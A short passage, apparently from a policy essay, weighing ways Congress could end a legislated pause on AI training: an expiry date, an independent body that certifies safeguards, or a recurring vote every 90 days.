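An expiry date would prevent this but would also change the bargaining. If the pause ended after six months, training could then proceed without limits unless the two sides had reached a deal, so the side that wanted looser rules would have a reason to wait. Congress could instead let an independent body end the pause once developers had shown that specified safeguards worked, though the two sides would then fight over who sat on that body and what counted as proof. Congress could also guarantee a vote every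 90 days on replacing the pause, which would give legislators more than the one chance the supercommittee had.
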